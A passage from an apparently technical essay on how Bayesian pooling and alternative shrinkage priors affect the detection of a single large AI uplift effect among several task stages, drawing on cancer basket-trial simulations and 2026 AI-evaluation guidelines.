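A more systematic way to be cautious is to choose the reported figure according to how much worse it is to understate an effect than to overstate it. The posterior mean is the best estimate if both errors are equally bad, but people rarely think about serious harm that way. If understating the log odds ratio is nine times as bad as overstating it by the same amount, the best single figure to report is the 90th percentile of the posterior. For the fifth stage, this is an odds ratio of 3.5 when tau is 0.44, but it still depends on tau, falling to 2.2 when tau is 0.2 and rising to 5.7 when tau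 is 1. This method keeps the protection against lucky results and adds the caution openly, so readers can dispute the factor of nine.

### Errors of size, sign and rank

Pooling can distort the size of the fifth stage's effect. It can also get the sign of an effect wrong or rank the stages in the wrong order, and these errors have different consequences.

In the five-stage example with a tau of 0.44, pooling raises the probability that AI helps at a stage with an observed effect of zero from 50% to 66%. If AI actually hurt performance slightly at that stage, the reported effect would have the wrong sign. This may have happened in Hong and colleagues' cloning task, where pooling turned an apparent disadvantage into an apparent benefit. For a safety decision, this error is usually less serious than understating a large effect, because both the reported and the true effects are small.

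Whether pooling changes the ranking of the stages depends on their standard errors. If these are equal, pooling moves the estimates closer together without changing their order. Lin, Louis and colleagues, in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, describe a more general condition under which raw estimates and posterior means give the same ranking. Even when the order stays the same, pooling makes the ranking less certain. The probability that the fifth stage has the largest true effect falls from 95% without pooling to 82% with a tau of 0.44 and 58% with a tau of 0.2.

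Pooling can change the order of the stages when their standard errors differ. Suppose mu is 0.3 and tau is 0.4. A hard stage has an observed odds ratio of 4.1 with a standard error of 0.66, and an easier stage has an observed odds ratio of 2.7 with a standard error of 0.30. After pooling, the odds ratios are 1.8 for the hard stage and 2.1 for the easier one, so the hard stage no longer ranks first. Yet it is still more likely to have a very large effect, with a 1.0% chance that its odds ratio exceeds 4, compared with 0.4% for the easier stage. Lin and colleagues point out that identifying the few highest values requires a different method from ranking them all. An evaluator looking for dangerous stages should therefore rank them by the probability that each exceeds a chosen threshold.

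The pooled estimates can also mislead readers about how much the stages differ. Thomas Louis drew attention to this problem in 1984. When mu and tau are known, the standard deviations are

raw estimates: tau / √(1 − B)

true effects: tau

posterior means: tau × √(1 − B)

Raw estimates are more spread out than the true effects because they contain noise, while posterior means are less spread out because each one averages over the values the effect could have, which removes the extremes. With a tau of 0.44 and a standard error of 0.45, the standard deviation is 0.63 for the raw estimates, 0.44 for the true effects and 0.30 for the posterior means. Among five stages, the largest true odds ratio would typically be 1.7 times the average one. That factor would be 2.1 if calculated from the raw estimates and 1.4 if calculated from the posterior means.

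Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, make the same point about using one set of estimates for several purposes. Posterior means are optimal under squared error for estimating individual values, but they can perform poorly for estimating the distribution of the true values or ranking them. Shen and Louis propose adjusted estimates designed to do all three well.

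The analyst can estimate the size of the largest effect directly by finding the largest effect in each posterior draw and averaging the results. Suppose all five stages have an observed odds ratio of 1.65 and experience with similar projects suggests a tau of 0.44. Every pooled odds ratio is then 1.65, so a table of posterior means would suggest that no stage stands out. But the true effects probably differ, and the expected largest log odds ratio corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4.

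### Evidence from cancer trials

Cancer researchers have tested this kind of pooling more thoroughly than anyone else. In a basket trial, patients with different types of tumour but the same genetic fault receive the same drug. Each tumour type is a "basket", and the drug's effect in each basket corresponds to AI's effect at each stage. Baskets often have only 20 or 30 patients, so researchers use multilevel models to share information between baskets. The simulated trials described below have no control arm, so researchers compare each basket's response rate with a rate too low to make the drug worth pursuing.

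Berry, Broglio and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian hierarchical modeling of patient subpopulations*, simulated three designs for a trial with four groups of patients. The first was Simon's two-stage design, a standard method that treats each group as a separate trial and can stop early if few patients respond. It had a 10% false positive rate and a 90% chance of detecting a worthwhile effect. The second was a Bayesian design that also analysed the groups separately but checked the results more often, and the third added a multilevel model. When the drug worked in every group, the multilevel design detected each group's effect at least 98% of the time. When the drug worked in none, it needed four to seven fewer patients per group than the separate Bayesian design. But when the drug worked in only one group, the multilevel design's chance of detecting that effect fell to 65%.

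Berry and colleagues still judged the multilevel design a strong one. Freidlin and Korn (2013) were less favourable in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*. They ran their own simulations and found that the patients' results contain too little information to determine whether pooling is appropriate. They suggest that simple pooling may be useful if there are strong scientific reasons to expect similar effects in every group.

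Chu and Yuan (2018) report detailed error rates in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*. They simulated trials with four tumour types and up to 30 patients per type, and counted a drug with a 20% response rate as ineffective. They set each design's threshold so that a drug that was ineffective in all four types would have a 10% false-positive rate in each.

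| Tumour types that respond | Effects detected, separate | Effects detected, pooled | False positives, separate | False positives, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, at 35% | 72% | 97% | none possible | none possible |
| One, at 35% | 72% | 57% | 10% | 26% |
| Three, at 45% | 95% | 99% | 10% | 55% |

In the second row, the model detects the one real effect less often and reports false effects more often, which is what critics of pooling in uplift studies worry about. When Chu and Yuan lowered the response rate of the other three types to 15%, the model detected the real effect even less often, 41% of the time. The estimated variance between tumour types increased when the types differed, from an average of 0.07 with all four responding to 1.01 with two responding, but not enough to prevent harmful pooling. With two types responding at 45%, each of the other two produced a false positive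 about 40% of the time.

Part of the problem was the prior. Chu and Yuan's main comparison used an inverse-gamma prior with very small parameters, a kind Gelman had criticised for concentrating near zero. With a half-normal prior on the variance, the model detected the single responding type 65% of the time, and false positives fell to 20%. Separate analyses still did better on both measures.

Cunanan, Iasonos and colleagues (2017), in *Variance prior specification for a basket trial design using Bayesian hierarchical modeling*, studied the effect of the prior by simulating five baskets with up to 20 patients each. The response rate was 45% where the drug worked and 15% where it did not, an odds ratio of 4.6. With 20 patients, the log odds of a 45% response rate have a standard error of 0.45, so the basket where the drug works is very similar to the fifth stage in the earlier example.

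| Prior for the variance between baskets | Effect detected when one basket responds | False positives in each of the other four | Effect detected in each basket when all five respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated near 0.1 | 52% | 38% | 100% |
| Loosely centred on 1 | 88% | 3% | 97% |
| Concentrated near 10 (almost no pooling) | 86% | 2% | 86% |

Under the tightest prior, the trial data had essentially no influence on the estimated standard deviation between baskets. The estimate was 0.11 in every scenario, even when one basket responded and the true value was 0.68. The moderate prior performed much better. It detected a single responding basket about as often as a model with almost no pooling, and it improved detection when every basket responded.

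These results weaken the argument against pooling, because they show that a multilevel model can detect one large effect among five if its prior allows for substantial differences. They also support the claim that the prior largely determines the outcome. Cunanan and colleagues conclude that no prior can be noninformative with so few baskets, and they recommend a uniform prior on the standard deviation with an upper limit above 1. But the moderate prior may not work as well for smaller effects. In Chu and Yuan's simulations, the difference between a 20% and a 35% response rate was an odds ratio of only 2.2, and even the half-normal prior reduced the chance of detecting it in a single tumour type.

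Uplift studies differ from these trials in two ways that could matter. Each basket contains different patients, so the errors are independent, unlike those in most uplift studies. An uplift study also has a control arm, which adds noise to each estimated effect. *Bayesian modelling strategies for borrowing of information in randomised basket trials* examines trials with control arms. In one of its case studies, the estimated effects in three groups were 2.5, 4.0 and 23.6 without borrowing. Two methods of borrowing, neither of them the standard normal model, raised the third estimate to 27.5 and 33.3, so borrowing does not always move an outlier closer to the other estimates.

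Chu and Yuan also warn that someone who can choose the amount of pooling after seeing the data can choose it to favour a particular result. This concern applies directly to AI developers evaluating their own products, who could use a tight prior to make a model's most dangerous capability look ordinary. A critic could also refuse to pool and publicise a chance result. Chu and Yuan propose setting the amount of pooling with a formula based on how similar the groups' results turn out to be. Researchers calibrate the formula by simulation and write it into the protocol before the trial starts, so nobody can adjust it afterwards.

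Researchers running an uplift study could also simulate their method of pooling and commit to it in advance. The next table shows the results that a simulation with fixed values of tau would give for the five-stage example if the true odds ratio for AI were 4.1 at the fifth stage and 1 at the other stages. A detection is an interval that lies entirely above an odds ratio of 1.

| tau used in the analysis | Effect detected at the fifth stage | False positives at each other stage |
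|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 88% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 84% | 2% |
| 0.44 | 70% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 10% |

Researchers who saw these figures before recruiting participants would have good reason to reject a prior that kept tau near 0.2, unless they had strong independent evidence that the stages were that similar.

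## Models that let one stage stand apart

The standard multilevel model gives the stage effects a normal distribution, which makes one very large effect among several small ones nearly impossible. For a given tau, it moves every equally precise estimate the same fraction of the way to the average, however extreme the estimate is. An analyst can relax this by using a distribution with heavier tails, giving each stage some probability of not belonging with the others, using a prior under which most effects are negligible and a few are large, or capping how far pooling may move any estimate.

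The table compares these methods for a stage with a standard error of 0.45, as in the five-stage example. It fixes mu at 0 and tau at 0.3, so only the shape of the model changes. The odds ratio in the first row is roughly the largest that chance would produce among five stages where AI has no effect.

| Observed odds ratio | Normal | Student-t | Mixture | Horseshoe | Capped at one standard error |
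|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 4.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 7.4 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 14 | 12 | 17 | 13 |

All five methods remove most of the apparent effect in a typical lucky result. Their estimates differ for an odds ratio of 4.1, which the normal model reduces to 1.5 and the mixture only to 2.9. Fixing mu and tau makes the normal model look worse than it would in a real study, where a very large result would raise the estimates of both.

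### Heavier tails

The simplest change replaces the normal distribution of stage effects with a Student-t distribution:

theta_k ~ Student-t(nu, mu, tau)

The degrees of freedom, nu, set how heavy the tails are. The distribution is almost normal when nu is 30 or more, and the table uses a nu of 4.

A general formula shows why heavier tails reduce the shrinkage of extreme results. Let m(y) be the probability density that the model gives to an estimate y before seeing it. For any distribution of stage effects,

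posterior mean = y_k + s_k² × (slope of log m at y_k)

Under the normal model, the second term pulls the estimate toward mu by s²(y − mu)/(s² + tau²), which keeps growing as y moves away from mu. Under the Student-t model, the pull far from mu is approximately

(nu + 1) × s² / (y − mu)

which shrinks toward zero. An observed odds ratio of 20 therefore survives largely intact.

The drawback is that, with the values in the table, the pull is strongest at observed odds ratios between 4 and 5, where it roughly halves the estimate. An evaluator would probably care a great deal about an effect of that size. The Student-t distribution mainly protects effects so large that nobody would overlook them. A study with five stages also contains almost no information about the right value of nu.

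### A probability of standing apart

Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed a more direct solution for cancer trials in 2016, the exchangeability-nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX. As *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (2024) sets it out, each group has two possible priors. In the notation used here,

with probability p_k: theta_k ~ Normal(mu, tau²)

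with probability 1 − p_k: theta_k ~ Normal(m_k, v_k)

Under the first, the stage is pooled with the others. Under the second, it stands apart, with a prior mean m_k and variance v_k of its own. The data then update the probability that the stage belongs with the rest:

updated p_k = p_k × f_pool / [p_k × f_pool + (1 − p_k) × f_apart]

Here f_pool is the density of the observed estimate under a normal distribution with mean mu and variance s_k² + tau², and f_apart is its density under a normal distribution with mean m_k and variance s_k² + v_k.

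The table assumes that p_k is 50%, m_k is 0 and v_k is 1. For an observed odds ratio of 4.1, f_pool is 0.026 and f_apart is 0.161, so the probability that the stage belongs with the others falls from 50% to 14%. The final estimate of 2.9 is a weighted average, on the log scale, of 1.5 (pooled) and 3.2 (standing apart). The mixture also works when the study has to estimate mu. In the five-stage example with tau at 0.2, the normal model gave the fifth stage an odds ratio of 1.6, while the mixture gives 2.9 if the prior for mu has a standard deviation of 1.

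Moderate results are harder to classify. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, cloning had an observed odds ratio of 0.82, and partial pooling with a tau of 0.3 raised the estimate to 1.17. If mu is fixed at the trial's average, the same mixture raises the probability that cloning belongs with the other tasks only from 50% to 56%. The mixture's estimate is 1.0, about halfway between 0.82 and 1.17, because the trial's results can't show which is right.

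The analyst has to choose p_k, but *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) notes that there is often little or no information for choosing it before a trial. Raising p_k from 50% to 90% lowers the estimate from 2.9 to 2.1 when the observed odds ratio is 4.1.

A very vague prior for the effect at a stage that stands apart makes the model less likely to let the stage stand apart, even though such a prior can look cautious. It spreads its probability over absurdly large effects, so it gives any realistic result a low probability. If the prior's standard deviation goes from 1 to 10, the probability of pooling a stage with an observed odds ratio of 2.7 rises from 36% to 77%, and its estimated odds ratio drops from 1.9 to 1.6.

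The mixture can include more than one pooled group. *An adaptive phase II basket trial design* (2017) describes this option for cancer trials and notes that patient groups thought dissimilar at the start may turn out to have similar outcomes. An uplift study could have one pooled group for text-based stages and another for physical ones, and still let any stage stand apart from both.

### Most effects small, a few large

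Carvalho, Polson and Scott developed the horseshoe prior, published in 2010, for problems with many possible effects, most of them negligible. In the form that *Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (2015) uses, rewritten in the notation of this discussion, it is

theta_k ~ Normal(0, tau² × lambda_k²)

lambda_k ~ half-Cauchy(0, 1)

Tau shrinks all the effects toward zero together, but a large lambda_k can exempt stage k. The model shrinks each stage's estimate toward zero by the fraction s²/(s² + tau² × lambda_k²). When tau equals s, the prior for this fraction is concentrated near 0 and 1, in the shape of a horseshoe, so it favors leaving an estimate almost unchanged or shrinking it almost to zero.

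The prior shrinks toward zero, not toward the average of the stages. If AI helped moderately at all five stages, the horseshoe would pull all five estimates toward no uplift. Adding a mean fixes this:

theta_k = mu + d_k

where d_k has the horseshoe prior. But the study must then work out both what the common effect is and which stages depart from it. If two of five stages show large effects and three show none, the data fit a low average with two exceptions nearly as well as a high average with three.

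Results also depend on the prior for tau, especially when the data say little about it, as Piironen and Vehtari (2016), in *On the Hyperprior Choice for the Global Shrinkage Parameter*, showed. They argue that the usual defaults leave more effects unshrunk than analysts expect, and they base the prior on a guess at the number of effects that are not zero. For K equally precise stages, the expected number that escape shrinkage is approximately

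K × tau / (s + tau)

With five stages and a standard error of 0.45, expecting one exception corresponds to a tau of about 0.11. A tau of 1 would imply more than three exceptions. For an observed odds ratio of 4.1, the estimate is 2.2 with the smaller tau and 3.2 with the larger. *Identifying treatment effect heterogeneity in dose-finding trials using Bayesian hierarchical models* (2018) suggests setting the scale another way, by matching the horseshoe to a simpler prior that gives each effect a stated probability of being nonzero.

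*Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* found that the scale hardly mattered in its check, but the only real effect in that check had a magnitude of 10. If we read that as ten standard errors, the equivalent in the five-stage example would be an odds ratio of about 90.

When data are sparse, estimates of effects that escape shrinkage can also become arbitrarily large, because those effects get no regularisation, as *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) explains. That could easily happen at a stage where nobody in the control arm succeeds. Piironen and Vehtari's later paper, *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors* (2017), introduced a regularised version that also shrinks the largest effects slightly. The horseshoe is also hard to compute because its posterior has a funnel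 shape that standard sampling methods explore poorly, as *Bayesian Regularization* (2019) describes.

### A cap on the correction

Efron and Morris took a different approach in 1971 and 1972. They observed that the usual Bayes estimate performs badly when the true value is far from the prior mean, and proposed compromises between that estimate and the raw result. Their limited-translation estimator applies ordinary shrinkage but never moves an estimate by more than a fixed number of standard errors, D:

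distance moved = the smaller of B_k × |y_k − mu| and D × s_k

With a standard error of 0.45 and D set at 1, pooling can't change the log odds ratio by more than 0.45, so the reported odds ratio can't fall below 64% of the observed one. Readers can check this limit without knowing about priors.

The cap also limits the expected error. If mu is fixed, an estimate that always moves by D standard errors has a squared bias of D² × s² and a variance of s², so its expected squared error is (1 + D²) × s². With D at 1, the expected error is never more than twice that of the raw estimate. The normal model in the first table has nearly five times the raw estimate's expected error when the true odds ratio is 4.1. At a stage where AI has no effect, the cap keeps most of the benefit of pooling, raising the expected error from 9% to 18% of the raw estimate's.

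*Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) reports similar figures for a cap of about half a standard error. The expected squared error was 0.42 times that of the raw estimate when the true value equalled the guess, and at most 1.25 times elsewhere. A smaller cap lowers the worst-case error but also reduces the improvement near the guess.

Efron and Morris applied the method to their 18 baseball players in the 1975 paper. A cap of 0.68 standard errors cut the highest possible expected error for any one player from 4.60 times that of the raw average to 1.52 times, while keeping 80% of the total reduction in error. Roberto Clemente, the best hitter, was batting .400 when the prediction was made and hit .346 over the rest of the season. Ordinary shrinkage predicted .290, and the capped version predicted .351. But total squared error was higher with the cap than with ordinary shrinkage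 (about 5.8 against 5.0). The cap also made the worst prediction worse, because that player had started the season badly by chance and needed the full correction.

A capped estimate comes without a credible interval or a probability of exceeding a threshold, because it isn't the mean of any posterior the analyst has calculated. It works best as a check reported beside a full model.

### Why five results can't choose the model

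In the five-stage example, the data provide little evidence about which model is right. If mu has a prior standard deviation of 1, the five results are almost as probable under a normal model with a tau of 0.44 as under the mixture with a tau of 0.2, with a ratio of 1.02 to 1. The estimated odds ratio at the fifth stage is 2.3 under the normal model and 2.9 under the mixture.

Medical statisticians face the same limit when they estimate a drug's effect in subgroups of patients. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, explain that a single variable usually divides patients into only two to five groups, which gives little information about how much the effect varies. Analysts therefore tend to use a normal model with one parameter for the spread. Wolbers and colleagues use the regularised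 horseshoe only when they model all the subgroups together, often 10 to 30.

In their simulations, every shrinkage method had a lower mean squared error than separate estimates. The models that included all the subgroups tended to have the lowest error and depended less on the prior, but they had slightly more bias and their credible intervals contained the true effect less reliably. An uplift study could reach ten effects by combining five stages with two levels of expertise, but the horseshoe would treat all ten as exchangeable even though the two effects at each stage would probably resemble each other.

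With five stages, the choice depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand. The mixture suits an analyst who thinks one stage may be different in kind and can put a probability on that. The horseshoe suits one who believes most effects are negligible, which is doubtful if AI gives everyone some general help. The cap is the easiest to defend for an analyst who has neither belief but wants to guarantee that pooling can't hide a result. Earlier studies with many tasks could give some evidence of how often one task differs greatly from the others, if their tasks resemble the stages in the new study.

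### Planning to find one large effect

The most useful step before the trial is to write down which stage, if any, the researchers expect AI to help with most. They can then leave that stage out of the pooling and give its effect a separate prior. Wolbers and colleagues allow for this in drug trials when there is a strong prior reason to expect a different effect in a subgroup, such as patients with a biomarker that the drug targets. The interval for that stage will be wider than it would be with pooling, which is a reason to name only one stage.

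The researchers also have to choose a prior for tau. Wolbers and colleagues discuss a rule, which they found to work well, that bases the prior on the effect the trial was designed to detect. If an uplift study is designed to detect an odds ratio of 2, the half-normal prior on tau gets a standard deviation of 0.69, the natural log of 2. Under this prior, the odds ratios at two stages would typically differ by a factor of 1.4, with a 5% chance that they differ by a factor of more than 8.5.

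Next, the researchers simulate the study. The following table uses the same assumptions as the first and counts a detection when the posterior probability that AI helps is at least 97.5%. It omits the cap because the cap gives no such probability.

| Method | Smallest observed odds ratio that counts | Chance of detecting a true odds ratio of 4.1 | False alarms where AI has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
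| No pooling | 2.4 | 88% | 2.5% |
| Normal | 4.9 | 34% | 0.02% |
| Student-t | 4.0 | 51% | 0.1% |
| Horseshoe | 4.0 | 51% | 0.1% |
| Mixture | 3.2 | 69% | 0.4% |

When mu and tau are fixed, each method flags a result if the observed odds ratio passes a cut-off. A normal model that required a probability of 93% instead of 97.5% would flag the same results as the mixture. Choosing between the distributions is therefore largely a choice between missed effects and false alarms, which the researchers could make openly by setting the required probability.

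A real simulation would estimate mu and tau in every simulated study. It would also include the correlation between results from the same people and any rule that people must pass one stage before attempting the next. It would cover several patterns of true effects: no effects, one large effect, several moderate effects, and equal effects at every stage.

A cancer-trial design by Neuenschwander and colleagues provides a template for letting one stage stand apart. Wojciekowski (2022), in *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)*, reproduces their simulations of a trial with two groups of 20 patients and two of 10. In one scenario, the response rate is 50% in one small group and 10% in the others. The prior gives each group a 50% chance of standing apart and a 25% chance of belonging to each of two pooled distributions, one centred on a low response rate and one on a higher rate.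 A group passes if there is a high posterior probability (90% for the larger groups, 80% for the smaller ones) that its response rate exceeds 10%, and if its posterior mean is above 20%. Wojciekowski simulated 10,000 trials in each of three scenarios and obtained chances of passing within one percentage point of the published ones. The 30,000 trials had only 2,314 different outcomes, which greatly reduced the computation. An uplift study with pass/fail results could use a similar double rule that requires both strong evidence and a large enough effect.

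### What to show afterwards

A report should show the unpooled estimates beside the pooled ones for several values of tau. The next table does this for the laboratory trial, using the normal model and treating the five estimates as independent. It also gives the posterior probability that each odds ratio exceeds 2, an illustrative threshold.

| Task | Odds ratio, no pooling | tau = 0.6 | tau = 0.3 | Chance it exceeds 2, no pooling | tau = 0.6 | tau = 0.3 |
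|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.36 | 14% | 12% | 9% |
| Cell culture | 1.79 | 1.68 | 1.55 | 37% | 28% | 17% |
| Cloning | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Virus production | 1.65 | 1.55 | 1.46 | 34% | 25% | 15% |
| Quantification | 1.65 | 1.51 | 1.44 | 37% | 27% | 16% |
| At least one task | | | | 78% | 63% | 40% |

The last row comes from the posterior of the largest effect. At a tau of 0.3, no single task has more than a 17% chance of an odds ratio above 2, but the chance that at least one task does is 40%. A reader who saw only the pooled odds ratios, which range from 1.17 to 1.55, would probably not expect the 40% figure.

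The table also shows which conclusions depend on tau. Cloning is very unlikely to have an odds ratio above 2 under any assumption about tau. For cell culture, virus production and quantification, pooling roughly halves the probability of an odds ratio above 2.

Researchers should choose the threshold before the trial and set it lower for harder stages, because the same odds ratio raises the chance of completing the whole chain more at those stages.

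### When missing a danger costs more than a false alarm

The earlier rule of reporting a high percentile of the posterior comes from comparing the costs of the two errors. Suppose that each unit by which the report understates an effect costs a, and each unit by which it overstates the effect costs b. Raising the reported figure d slightly saves a × P(theta > d) and costs b × P(theta < d). The two balance when

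P(theta < d) = a / (a + b)

When a is nine times b, this gives the 90th percentile used earlier. For a normal posterior, that is the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations.

Ranking stages by the 90th percentile instead of the pooled odds ratio changes which ones look most worrying. In the laboratory trial with a tau of 0.6, cell culture has the highest pooled odds ratio, at 1.7. At the 90th percentile, quantification is highest at 2.7, while virus production and cell culture are both about 2.5. Only 13 people succeeded at quantification, so a large effect there is harder to rule out. Reporting the 90th percentile gives developers a reason to run larger studies, since more data usually lower it when the true effect is small.

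The same reasoning gives a probability threshold for a yes-or-no decision. If failing to act on a real danger is nine times as bad as acting on a false alarm, the evaluator should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds 10%. If the danger level is an odds ratio of 2, cell culture, virus production and quantification would pass that threshold in every column of the table, pipetting would pass unless tau were as low as 0.3, and cloning would not pass in any column.

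An asymmetric loss could also change how much pooling is best, because the amount of shrinkage that minimises squared error may not minimise an asymmetric loss. *Efficient Empirical Bayes prediction under check loss using Asymptotic Risk Estimates* (2015) develops a way to tune shrinkage for such a loss from the data. That method relies on having many quantities to estimate, so with five stages the analyst would have to compare different amounts of pooling by simulation.

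### What two 2026 proposals ask for

None of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers pooling across stages, but several would support the practices above. They recommend registering the analysis in advance, setting a threshold for practical importance, reporting effect sizes with intervals, and repeating the analysis under alternative models. Showing results for several values of tau would be one way to do the last of these. The guidelines also recommend reporting tau², but as a measure of how much effects vary between individuals. They come closest to comparing stages when they list task characteristics among the differences researchers should plan to examine.

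Two of the guidelines' requirements are less suited to a search for one dangerous stage. The first is a single primary outcome, or a composite with weights justified in advance. A study of five stages could meet this requirement by making its primary outcome either completion of the chain or the probability that any stage exceeds its threshold. The second is a significance level of 0.005, which is meant to keep early false positives from misleading a young field. For a stage with a standard error of 0.45 and a true odds ratio of 4.1, that level reduces the chance of detection without pooling from 88% to 62%. The level makes sense for scientific claims, but using it assumes that false alarms are worse than missed effects. The guidelines soften this cutoff by having researchers treat P values as a continuum of evidence.

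The threshold-exceedance framework that Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026 doesn't pool stages either. A gain at one stage can decide the verdict, so a large effect there isn't lost in an average.

But the Bonferroni correction that the framework uses to guard against chance findings also makes real gains harder to detect. The scoring scheme has five measures for each stage and four for the whole plan, or 29 measures for a plan with five stages. If the correction covers all 29, and about 45 people plan with AI and 90 without it, a gain of half a standard deviation has only about a one-in-three chance of reaching significance in the generative comparison. It would also have to pass the revisionist comparison.

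The framework requires the observed gain to be at least 10% of the scale. When the observed gain is exactly 10%, the chance that the true gain is at least that large is only about half, or lower if the measure stood out from many others by luck. A multilevel model could replace the significance test and the minimum gain with a single condition, such as a 90% posterior probability that the true gain exceeds 10% of the scale.

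Gupta and colleagues' data would suit such a model. The experts scored each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, so no one was dropped from later comparisons because of weak early work. But the results also call for care in choosing what to pool. Only one of the four weapon domains met the standard for material uplift, and in at least one domain the generative and revisionist comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. A model that treated those two effects as draws from one distribution would pull both toward an average near zero. A safer analysis would pool stages only within one domain and one type of comparison, and report the framework's unpooled conclusion beside the pooled estimate.
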